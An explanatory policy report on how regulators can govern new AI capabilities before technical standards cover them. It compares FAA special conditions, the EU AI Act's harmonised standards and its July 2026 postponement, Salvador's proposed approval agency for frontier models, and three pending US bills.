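# Governing new AI capabilities before technical standards cover them

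## What technical standards do, and what is missing when a capability is new

Safety regulation usually works in two layers. A legislature or regulator sets a legal requirement, often in a sentence or two. A technical standard, a published document usually written by a standards body, then explains in detail how to meet or test that requirement. For lifts, toys and aircraft, technical standards largely settle what "safe enough" means in practice.

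This arrangement works less well for AI systems because they can turn out to do things that no standard covers. A regulator then has to act without a standard, wait for one, or let the developer choose how to show that the system is safe. There is disagreement over which course is best.

### From a legal requirement to an approval

In the United States, a manufacturer needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can produce and sell a new airliner design. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for the most capable AI models, describes the process. The manufacturer brings its design to the FAA, and the two work out a set of tests, from load tests on the ground to flights in a wide range of conditions. The FAA approves the design once it verifies that the test results show compliance.

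That process has four steps. First, the law sets a requirement. Second, a technical standard makes the requirement precise. Third, the manufacturer uses a means of compliance, which is a test, analysis or design method, to show that it has met the requirement. Paul Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, puts testing at the centre of this step, but adds that manufacturers can sometimes rely on analysis, inspection, earlier approvals or the architecture of the system. Finally, the regulator, or someone it has authorised, makes a finding of compliance, the formal decision that the design meets the requirement.

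Technical standards are seldom compulsory in themselves. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *Section 23.2010* (2024) requires applicants to use a means of compliance that the agency has accepted, "which may include consensus standards". In the EU, a product that meets a harmonised standard (one made at the European Commission's request to support a law) is legally presumed to comply with that law once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees must prove that the product does not comply.

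### Ten minutes of light and an "appropriate" level of accuracy

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on emergency lighting in large aircraft sets specific, measurable requirements. The 2010 edition requires the power supply of each emergency lighting unit to maintain the required brightness for at least 10 minutes "at the critical ambient conditions after emergency landing". Measured every 40 inches along the centreline of the main aisle, at armrest height, the brightness must average at least 0.05 foot-candle (about half a lux, somewhat brighter than full moonlight), and no reading may fall below 0.01. SAE, an engineering society that publishes standards for vehicles and aircraft, adds criteria for the design and placement of power supplies, controls and light fixtures. An inspector can check the brightness and duration with a light meter and a clock. Somebody still has to work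 out which conditions are hardest on the batteries, but two competent people should reach the same verdict.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters 91 percent of the time. The Act requires the company to declare the software's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether 91 percent is enough or whether agreement with recruiters is the right thing to measure.

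Recital 74 in the Act's preamble helps a little by tying the level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The legislators left measurement for later by requiring the Commission, in Article 15, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared the article's terms with machine learning research, hoping to help the people who now have to write those methods.

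In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that two things are missing: an official decision about how much failure is acceptable, and a way to check a system against it. Aviation has both. For a function as critical as flight control, they cite a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour. They propose that a public authority set a comparable number for an AI system and specify the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then estimate the system's real failure rate by feeding it many slightly altered inputs. They acknowledge that the test covers accidental errors but not deliberate attacks. Article 15 requires resilience against both, so their proposal would define only part of what "appropriate" means.

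A precise requirement can also fail to address the danger. In the early 1980s, the FAA's cabin lighting rule specified brightness at armrest level, and the lamps were typically in the ceiling. An expert committee had found from past accidents that smoke from burning fuel and cabin material could hide those lamps, so a cabin could pass the test and still leave passengers unable to see the way out. In 1984 the FAA added a requirement for escape-path marking near the floor, which set a goal instead of a brightness. Each passenger must be able to identify the path and the exits when every light source more than four feet above the floor is obscured. The agency noted that strip lights, signs, reflective materials or a combination of them might meet this requirement.

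### Novel capabilities and three kinds of gap

For a regulator, a novel capability is something an AI system can do, or a way people can use it, that existing requirements and tests did not anticipate. A model that transcribes speech twice as well as its predecessor may be a scientific advance without raising a new regulatory question, because the old test still measures the right thing. The interim is the time between the appearance of a novel capability and the adoption of a standard that covers it.

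Rulebooks fall short of new capabilities in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes no requirement covers a new capability. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its list of banned practices did not include AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, although other laws, including criminal law, could already apply to some of this conduct. "Nudification" apps spread, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cited an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" in its preamble. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of systems that were not built to make such images but could foreseeably produce them must now have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, adequacy depends on the state of the art and on demonstrated results, but there is no published test for it.

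In other cases a requirement exists without a test. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and heavier duties on providers of the largest ones. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for standards to support those duties. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which offers practical guidance but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring.

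The remaining kind of gap occurs when a test exists but does not fit the new system. Aviation authorities have long relied on DO-178, a standard for aircraft software that requires developers to trace the software through its life cycle and show that it performs its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. This suits conventional code, in which programmers write specific lines to meet each requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody can point to the line that makes it recognise a runway. Levy and Perl describe attempts to prove mathematically that small networks are safe, including one for avoiding mid-air collisions, but the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, has set up a working group on the problem in coordination with the EU's aviation regulator.

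A standard can also cover a technology without meeting the law's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how organisations should manage their AI work. The European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

### Who writes standards, and why they take years

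Governments write few technical standards themselves. Most come from private or semi-public bodies that convene experts from industry, universities, public agencies and civil society.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide through national standards bodies. By July 2026, their joint AI committee had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, founded in 2021, which had published 18 documents and had 35 in development. RTCA, an American non-profit organisation, publishes DO-178. ASTM International began with materials testing and now also writes standards for small aircraft.

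The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that does research on measurement and publishes guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework organises a company's work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, though Levy and Perl call it a de facto global reference.

A standards body's text gains legal weight only when a public authority accepts it, sometimes only in part. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced much of the prescriptive detail for small aeroplanes with performance goals and allowed consensus standards as a way of meeting them. In May 2025 the FAA accepted ASTM's main standard for such aircraft, but with changes of its own. In its list of accepted standards, the FAA rejects dozens of clauses in one ASTM document and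 notes that the document offers no way to show that a seaplane floats adequately. Even mature standards have gaps, and here the regulator has a routine for dealing with them. A seaplane builder can use the older rules or ask the FAA to accept another method, under a procedure the agency published in 2017.

Consensus is slow, partly for good reasons. Competing companies and national delegations have to agree on one text, and the drafters have to answer objections from members and outside parties. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, took nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and controls its work. The Commission asked for a set of AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), did not go out for public enquiry until 30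 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC closed the approval stage on 11 June 2026, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced that they would skip the final formal vote on AI standards if the enquiry went well, and leave the comments for the next edition. They called the step exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but it means publishing a text with known objections unanswered.

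EN 18286 changes little for the company with the 91 percent figure, since good record-keeping does not establish how accurate a hiring tool should be, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything". The presumption of conformity reaches only the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* makes explicit. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. In its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for accuracy, the German standards institute DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the project's starting date, and it lists the same date for robustness. An earlier call for experts, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, placed both subjects in a single planned framework with logging, transparency and human oversight.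 Article 15 begins to apply to the first group of high-risk systems on 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the new projects began.

The process is under pressure to become both faster and more open. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October on Commission proposals to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies a larger role in it. The following month, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) described Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho's call for more openness in how AI standards are written. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict whenever wider participation brings in more comments to resolve.

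### Three positions on the interim

Some people want regulators to write requirements case by case as novel systems arrive. Aviation authorities do this with special conditions, which are binding safety rules for a single aircraft design with an unusual feature. Others would wait for the standards, so that developers know what they must show before the law requires it. The EU did this when it postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. A third group favors broad duties, under which the law states the required outcome and each developer chooses its own method and must justify that choice.

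Much of the disagreement between the three approaches concerns four questions. The first is who will notice that a capability is new, since case-by-case rules are useless if nobody does, and a company eager to release a product has little reason to volunteer the fact. The second is whether anyone can write a sound test before researchers agree on how to measure the capability. The third is how long the interim will last, which affects the appeal of waiting because people go on using the systems in the meantime. The fourth is who will check the developer's work afterwards, as all three approaches require. This could be the regulator, an outside body or the developer's own staff acting on the regulator's behalf.

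## Writing requirements for each system as it arrives

When existing requirements don't cover a feature of a new product, the most direct response is to write a requirement for that product. Aviation authorities have done this for decades with special conditions, and some people want AI regulators to have the same power over models with novel capabilities.

A regulator that writes requirements for one product at a time doesn't need a whole industry to agree on how to test every future product, and reaching that agreement can take years. It can study an actual design, and the company that wants approval has good reason to explain it. A badly written rule does limited damage, because it binds only one product and the regulator can write a better rule for the next.

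*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's case for FAA-style approval of AI models, opens with a medicine sold without a regulator's review. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. The episode is a better argument for testing before sale than for rules tailored to each product, which are most useful when nobody has yet worked out what to test for. An ordinary requirement to test for toxicity would have caught the poison.

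### How the FAA writes a rule for one aircraft

The manufacturer first describes its design to the FAA. Agency engineers then check the design for features that the regulations for that class of aircraft do not properly cover. The FAA's *Special conditions*, section 21.16 of the US aviation regulations, which dates from 1967, governs the next step.

The FAA can impose special conditions on an aircraft only if it finds that the existing regulations lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for it, and that the reason is a "novel or unusual design feature". If the FAA decides that its rule on emergency exits is too weak for every airliner, it has to amend the rule and can't simply impose a tougher version on the next applicant. A feature that is new to the industry needs no special condition if the old requirements and tests still work. But once the agency has made both findings, the wording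 is mandatory. It "prescribes" special conditions and can't approve the feature without them while it waits for a standard.

The FAA and the manufacturer work out the details in an issue paper, a running document on one significant problem in a certification project. The FAA describes the problem and gives its position, the manufacturer responds, and the FAA eventually records how they resolved it. The issue paper is a working record, but it can lead to a special condition, which section 11.19 of the FAA's rules, *What is a special condition?*, defines as a regulation.

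The FAA normally publishes a proposed special condition and invites comments before making it final. Section 11.38 of its rules allows the agency to issue the condition first and take comments afterwards if waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on a nearly identical condition and new comments are unlikely. Skipping a repeat consultation is easy to defend, but postponing a first one to meet a delivery date is harder to justify, because outside experts may not see the condition until the manufacturer has designed around it.

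The special condition then joins the certification basis, the full list of requirements that the design must meet. Most are general regulations that were in force when the manufacturer applied. For each requirement, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a means of compliance, such as a test. Because the requirement is separate from the test, they can adopt a better test during the project without rewriting the regulation.

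### The A380 and the meaning of "equivalent"

The American certification basis for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, includes 32 special conditions, according to Salvador. One covers the stairways between the aircraft's two full-length passenger decks. Another covers "alpha floor", an automatic function that adds engine thrust when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and risks losing lift. Others cover crashworthiness and protecting the aircraft's electronics from powerful radio and radar transmitters.

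The A380's thirty-two special conditions made up at most a percent or two of the requirements it had to meet. The general requirements for large aeroplanes run to thousands of detailed conditions. One, for example, sets a minimum climb gradient of 1.2 percent for twin-engined aircraft from 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA could rely on established rules for nearly everything and concentrate on the few features that were new.

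Those established rules also help the FAA decide how strict to be. Under section 21.16, a special condition must give the design "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". For the stairways, the FAA can ask whether someone on the upper deck has as good a chance of getting out as someone in a conventional cabin, and write a condition that closes any gap, without having to decide from scratch how much risk passengers should accept. Engineers who disagree about the answer can argue from evacuation trials and accident records. The comparison also protects the manufacturer, because a novel feature doesn't justify demanding far more safety than the FAA expects of everyone else.

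Writing requirements for a specific system doesn't guarantee that they will be good ones. The FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, but still had to ground the US fleet in 2013 after two of the batteries overheated.

A regulator may have no suitable baseline for an AI model with a new capability. Suppose a developer trains a model that can run a company's accounts for weeks without supervision. The regulator could compare it with earlier models, but perhaps nobody ever approved those. The regulator could also compare it with a human accountant, but a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of companies in the same week, rather than the few clients affected by one accountant's bad habit.

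The regulator could also set a numerical limit on risk. The FAA does this for commercial space launches, where the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one casualty in ten thousand launches. Salvador considers such precision unrealistic for frontier AI, which has little accident history to calculate from. The regulator could instead rule out clearly unacceptable risks and require developers to reduce the rest as far as is reasonably practicable.

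Whichever option the regulator chose, it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the official decision that Levy and Perl found missing. In aviation, existing rules largely settle this before an unusual design arrives. An AI regulator might have to settle it while ruling on one company's product, and in practice that ruling would set policy for the whole industry.

### Neural networks in the cockpit

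Neural networks do not fit aviation software standards, which were written for conventional code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and a longer edition in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. EASA has left more autonomous systems for later.

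Under the guidance, a developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera that finds runways, these might include weather, lighting and types of runway marking. The developer then shows that the training data represent those conditions and that the system performs well on data not used in training. Users must also get explanations they can act on. The guidance isn't binding, but it gives EASA and an applicant a starting point for agreeing on requirements for a particular product. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications.

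The runway camera is easier to regulate than a frontier model. An aviation authority can hold the camera to the failure limits that already apply to a conventional landing aid with the same job. The authority therefore knows how reliable the camera has to be, but proving that the camera is that reliable is difficult. A regulator of frontier models would often lack both a reliability target and a way to prove that a model meets it.

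### An approval process for frontier models

Salvador's proposal would create an agency, provisionally called the Federal AI Administration, to approve any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A board of agency officials and independent machine learning experts would oversee each major project and decide whether it could move to the next stage.

Salvador wants the first approval to come before training, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could use it secretly, as soon as it exists. The developer would describe the model's design, training data and intended use, and predict its capabilities at several points during training. It would also have to show that its data centres were secure and that its safety measures could handle capabilities somewhat beyond those predicted. The agency would then issue a training authorisation.

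Salvador would use the several months it takes to train a frontier model to draw up the certification basis. The agency would lead on the requirements, and the developer would lead on the experiments to show that the model meets them. In aviation, this planning is a separate stage before any testing. Doing it during training saves time and lets the agency respond to abilities that emerge along the way. The agency would have a few months to do the kind of work that has taken standards bodies years.

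Salvador wants every requirement to be demonstrable, meaning that there is, or soon will be, a test that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from models that don't. Requirements should also be specific and ideally include a number, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a published test for social bias. The list as a whole should be comprehensive enough that a model meeting every item is safe to release in its intended setting.

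In one of Salvador's examples, evaluators discover during training that a model will be able to navigate the internet and use websites by itself. The agency responds with a special condition requiring the model to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. This would be fairly easy to test. Evaluators could build a few hundred websites, put some pages off limits and count how often the model opened them.

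But a model could comply with every robots.txt file and still buy the wrong product, or submit false information through a form it was allowed to open. A requirement broad enough to rule out these failures, such as "do not harm website owners or users", would be much harder to test. Salvador acknowledges that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and suggests that early lists lean towards broad principles while regulators gain experience. The first models through the process would then face the requirements that are hardest to check.

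After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments and use the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency would get full access to the model, repeat some of the experiments without announcing which ones, and add its own tests. FAA pilots similarly fly new aircraft to check the manufacturer's results. If the model fell short, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model, or seek approval for a narrower use. Changing the model would mean repeating a large share of the tests, so Salvador expects that developers may prefer the narrower use.

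When the agency approved a model, it would list the permitted uses, and deploying the model for any other use would be illegal. The agency could inspect the developer, require new tests as people found ways to make the model more capable, and suspend or withdraw its approval after a serious problem.

Salvador chose aviation as the main pattern partly because of its safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time of writing in 2024. That figure leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the FAA had certified. It also predates a midair collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67. And it doesn't separate the effect of special conditions from the effects of pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation.

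### The obstacles Salvador concedes

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador grades a dozen obstacles to approval regulation and calls five of them "deep", meaning that it will not succeed without significant further work on them. The five include writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets it, and choosing a computing threshold that still makes sense as training gets cheaper.

The most serious difficulty may be writing the list of requirements. The FAA requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated, because somebody foresaw that this could happen. Aviation has had more than a century to discover what can go wrong, often through accidents, while AI regulators have had a few years. They would miss harms that nobody had thought of, and Salvador warns that they might assume the worst future harm will resemble the worst past one. Weaknesses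 that seem tolerable separately could also combine to cause a disaster, even in a model that met every requirement.

Enforcement is also a hard problem. A developer could win approval for one model and secretly run another, or use an unapproved model internally. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned about the devices when an employee defied instructions and told them. Salvador recommends protecting whistleblowers and developing ways to confirm that the running model is the approved one, but does not consider the problem solved.

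The remaining major obstacle is delay. Salvador accepts that approval would slow American developers, in an industry where no company's lead lasts more than a year. Regulators get faster with practice, but slowly. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, and even 11 months would be a very long wait for an AI developer.

### Three bills in Congress

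*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals by members of the US Congress that would give the government some of these powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would test models | Power over a particular model |
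|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Release would require approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a House bill from July | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

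The FAA can block an aircraft model, but it can also write a special condition to tell the manufacturer what it must do to win approval. When a regulator can only refuse approval, the developer has to guess what the regulator would accept.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the aviation system because a developer would need permission before each release. The regulator could ask for changes before giving permission, even if the law has no formal equivalent of a special condition. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

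Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even internally, which would help address the secret use that worries Salvador. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Like a special condition, such an order would be binding and aimed at a particular danger, but it would govern how a company develops its models as well as what it releases.

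In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have few formal ways to specify what would make it acceptable.

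The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began in July as a bill for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described its main features as independent audits, incident reporting and duties that varied with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since put forward a revised version. The revised version would set no binding standards, so it is the least suited of the three to writing requirements for one model.

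Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act consider a light touch a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification of AI systems, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He would rather have verifiers compete and answer for real-world results. This is a good argument against detailed permanent rules, but a weaker one against special conditions, which regulators write because the permanent rules have fallen behind.

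Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) takes the opposite view. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and warned against leaving that job to AI companies.

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Of the three frontier bills, only the SAFE AI Act has bipartisan sponsors, and just one of them is a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again in a new Congress under Democratic control.

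### Expertise, competitors and general-purpose models

Even a well-drafted law would need staff to carry it out. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a profession that mostly works outside government. Only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government, according to 2020 research that Salvador cites. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues, about a separate proposal for approving models, that an approval requirement has real force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

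Salvador replies that an AI regulator could be much smaller than the FAA, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The institute counts roughly five, and suggests that with so few, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment that relies on a new industry of private assessors. The regulator could bring in academics for particular projects. It could also charge developers fees, as the FDA does to fund slightly more than half of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

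This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Salvador expected each developer to release a new generation of models every year or two, whereas leading developers now release new models every few months. Five companies can keep a regulator very busy at that rate. But the other approaches also need experts, either to write the standards that a regulator waits for or to judge a developer's own method.

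Competitors might also complain of unequal treatment. If one developer's model learns to operate a computer in March, the regulator might impose a special condition requiring four months of testing. When a rival's similar model arrives in June, the regulator might be more relaxed and ask for only four weeks. Aviation has some protection against this because the FAA publishes its special conditions, so manufacturers can see what it has asked of others, and the requirement of equivalent safety limits how much two conditions can differ. For years, the agency wrote nearly identical conditions on radio interference for successive aircraft before it adopted a general rule.

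An AI regulator could likewise publish its conditions and apply the same condition to every model with a given capability. But it would find it harder to keep them consistent without an established level of safety to refer to. The first developer would also have to work out a test that later applicants could copy.

Salvador is more concerned about newcomers, since experienced companies tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. *Certified Safe* treats this as a minor obstacle that subsidies and extra help from the regulator could overcome. That seems optimistic, because a subsidy that covers a newcomer's fees doesn't give it a record of successful applications. But general rules can be unfair to newcomers too. A rule written around existing products may make approval impossible for a company with an unusual design, and a special condition gives that company a way to get approved.

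The comparison with aviation is weakest on what the product is for. An airliner carries people and cargo between airports, within limits on weight, speed and altitude that its manufacturer sets in advance, so the FAA knew how an A380 would be used. People use a single general-purpose model to do homework, write software and look for security flaws, and they keep finding new uses for it, so nobody can say how a model that is open to the public will be used.

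Salvador proposes approving each model for a particular setting. For example, a model for trusted employees inside an AI lab might face fewer requirements on bias than one for the public. This works best when the setting is narrow. If the company that sells software for ranking job applicants added automated video interviews, it could probably agree on a sensible special condition with a regulator, because both would know what the feature was for and who might suffer if it went wrong. Approving a model for "public use" leaves many more possible uses and harms to consider.

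For problems that appear after release, Salvador relies on repeated testing, incident reports and the power to withdraw approval. Aviation does this well. In early 2024, the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until airlines could inspect them. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people worldwide may have copies that no agency can recall. The certification basis for such a model would have to cover in advance whatever its users might later discover, which Salvador already considers the most threatening obstacle.

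## Waiting until the standards are ready

A special condition lets a regulator impose a requirement before a standard exists. The European Union instead postponed legal duties under its AI Act when the standards that were supposed to explain them fell behind.

Supporters of waiting think it unfair to hold a company to "an appropriate level of accuracy" before anyone has published a way to achieve it. The argument is especially strong in the EU, where following an official standard gives a company a legal advantage that it can't get from its own method, however good.

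### How a European standard gains legal force

The European Commission first sends the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request listing the legal requirements it wants the standards to cover. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, then writes the text. Commission officials sit in on the meetings to catch problems early, but the Commission says they do not take part in the drafting.

Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the request and the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act, so a company can see which of its duties are covered.

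Once a standard has been cited, a company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that follows only part of a standard still gets the presumption for that part.

Take the company whose software ranks job applicants and agrees with experienced recruiters 91 percent of the time. Suppose a cited standard required it to compare the software with at least three recruiters, report the results separately for men and women, and reach 85 percent agreement for both. If the company met the standard, an authority that still considered the software inaccurate would have to prove it. Without the standard, the company would have to justify its own measure of accuracy, and it might not learn whether the authority agreed until after it had sold the product.

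The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under anti-discrimination law. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence. Companies are free to ignore the standards, but many would rather wait for them. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, explains in *Common Specifications* that businesses without a standard often face costly outside assessments and reach the market later.

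### When the Commission can write its own specification

If standards are missing, the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications. Following them brings the same presumption of conformity as following a standard.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if two conditions in *Article 41* of the EU AI Act are met. First, either no standards body accepted its request for standards, or the standards were late, did not comply with the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must have cited no standard for the requirement in question and must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period". Article 41 doesn't define that period, so if CEN and CENELEC are a year late but promise a standard by next spring, the Commission can argue that it has to keep waiting.

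A common specification is also harder to ignore than a harmonised standard, because a company that prefers its own method must show that it is at least equivalent to the specification. Article 40 requires no such comparison with a harmonised standard. However, the specification is temporary, because the Commission must repeal it after citing a standard on the same subject.

In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of "alternative solutions" if the standards were late, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. By October the Commission had ruled out common specifications for the time being. Officials told EU lawmakers that they had neither the time nor the resources, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines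 amid delays to technical standards* described the Commission's work on a less demanding option, interim guidelines for companies that would explain the law but not bring the presumption of conformity.

The Commission's reluctance to write a specification was understandable. Its staff would have had to decide how to measure the accuracy of a hiring tool, which the experts on JTC 21 had not yet settled, and then discard their answer when the standard arrived. Companies that had built their testing around the specification might have had to change their tests. But by declining to write even a rough specification, the Commission strengthened the case for delay, since companies could fairly complain that they had nothing to follow.

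### The case for delay

If the hiring company had tried to comply early, it might have spent six months collecting recruiters' judgments to compare with its software's rankings. The eventual standard might then have required a comparison with hires' job performance, on which the company had collected no data. A company in this position has to pay for compliance work twice, and the first round may not help applicants.

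European Union legislators made a broader version of this argument when they postponed the duties in the July 2026 amendment. In its preamble, they blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, along with delays in setting up national authorities. They concluded that applying the duties on the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs.

Guidance on which systems counted as high-risk was also late. It was due in February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). That was less than eleven weeks before the first duties were due to apply. The EU institutions had already agreed in principle to postpone those duties, but a company that had prepared for the original date would have spent most of the preceding two years without official guidance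 on whether the duties applied to it.

Certain high-risk systems need an assessment by an outside body, and a national authority has to approve that body first. Hanane Taidi, head of TIC Council, a trade association for testing and inspection companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Until they did, assessors could not get approval. A company that had met every requirement might therefore still have had nobody to certify it, because of the states' delay rather than any vagueness in its duties.

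The uncertainty may be hardest on small firms, because a large company can hire lawyers and test its product in several ways at once. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties to start only when standards and official guidance were available. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

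When the Commission consulted small firms, they asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Their difficulties are a better reason to finish the standards than to move the date.

### What the July 2026 amendment did

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the high-risk duties apply after a transition period, which would begin once the Commission formally decided that enough compliance support was available. Standards would count as support, but so would common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. The proposal also set final dates on which the duties would apply whether or not the support was ready.

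The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. The Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 became law in July.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirmed that support was available, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
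| Systems covered through the product laws in Annex I, such as safety components of medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirmed that support was available, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The final dates do not depend on the standards. The preamble urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the duties will apply even if they are not ready. If there is still no standard for accuracy on 2 December 2027, the hiring company will have to choose its own measure and defend it.

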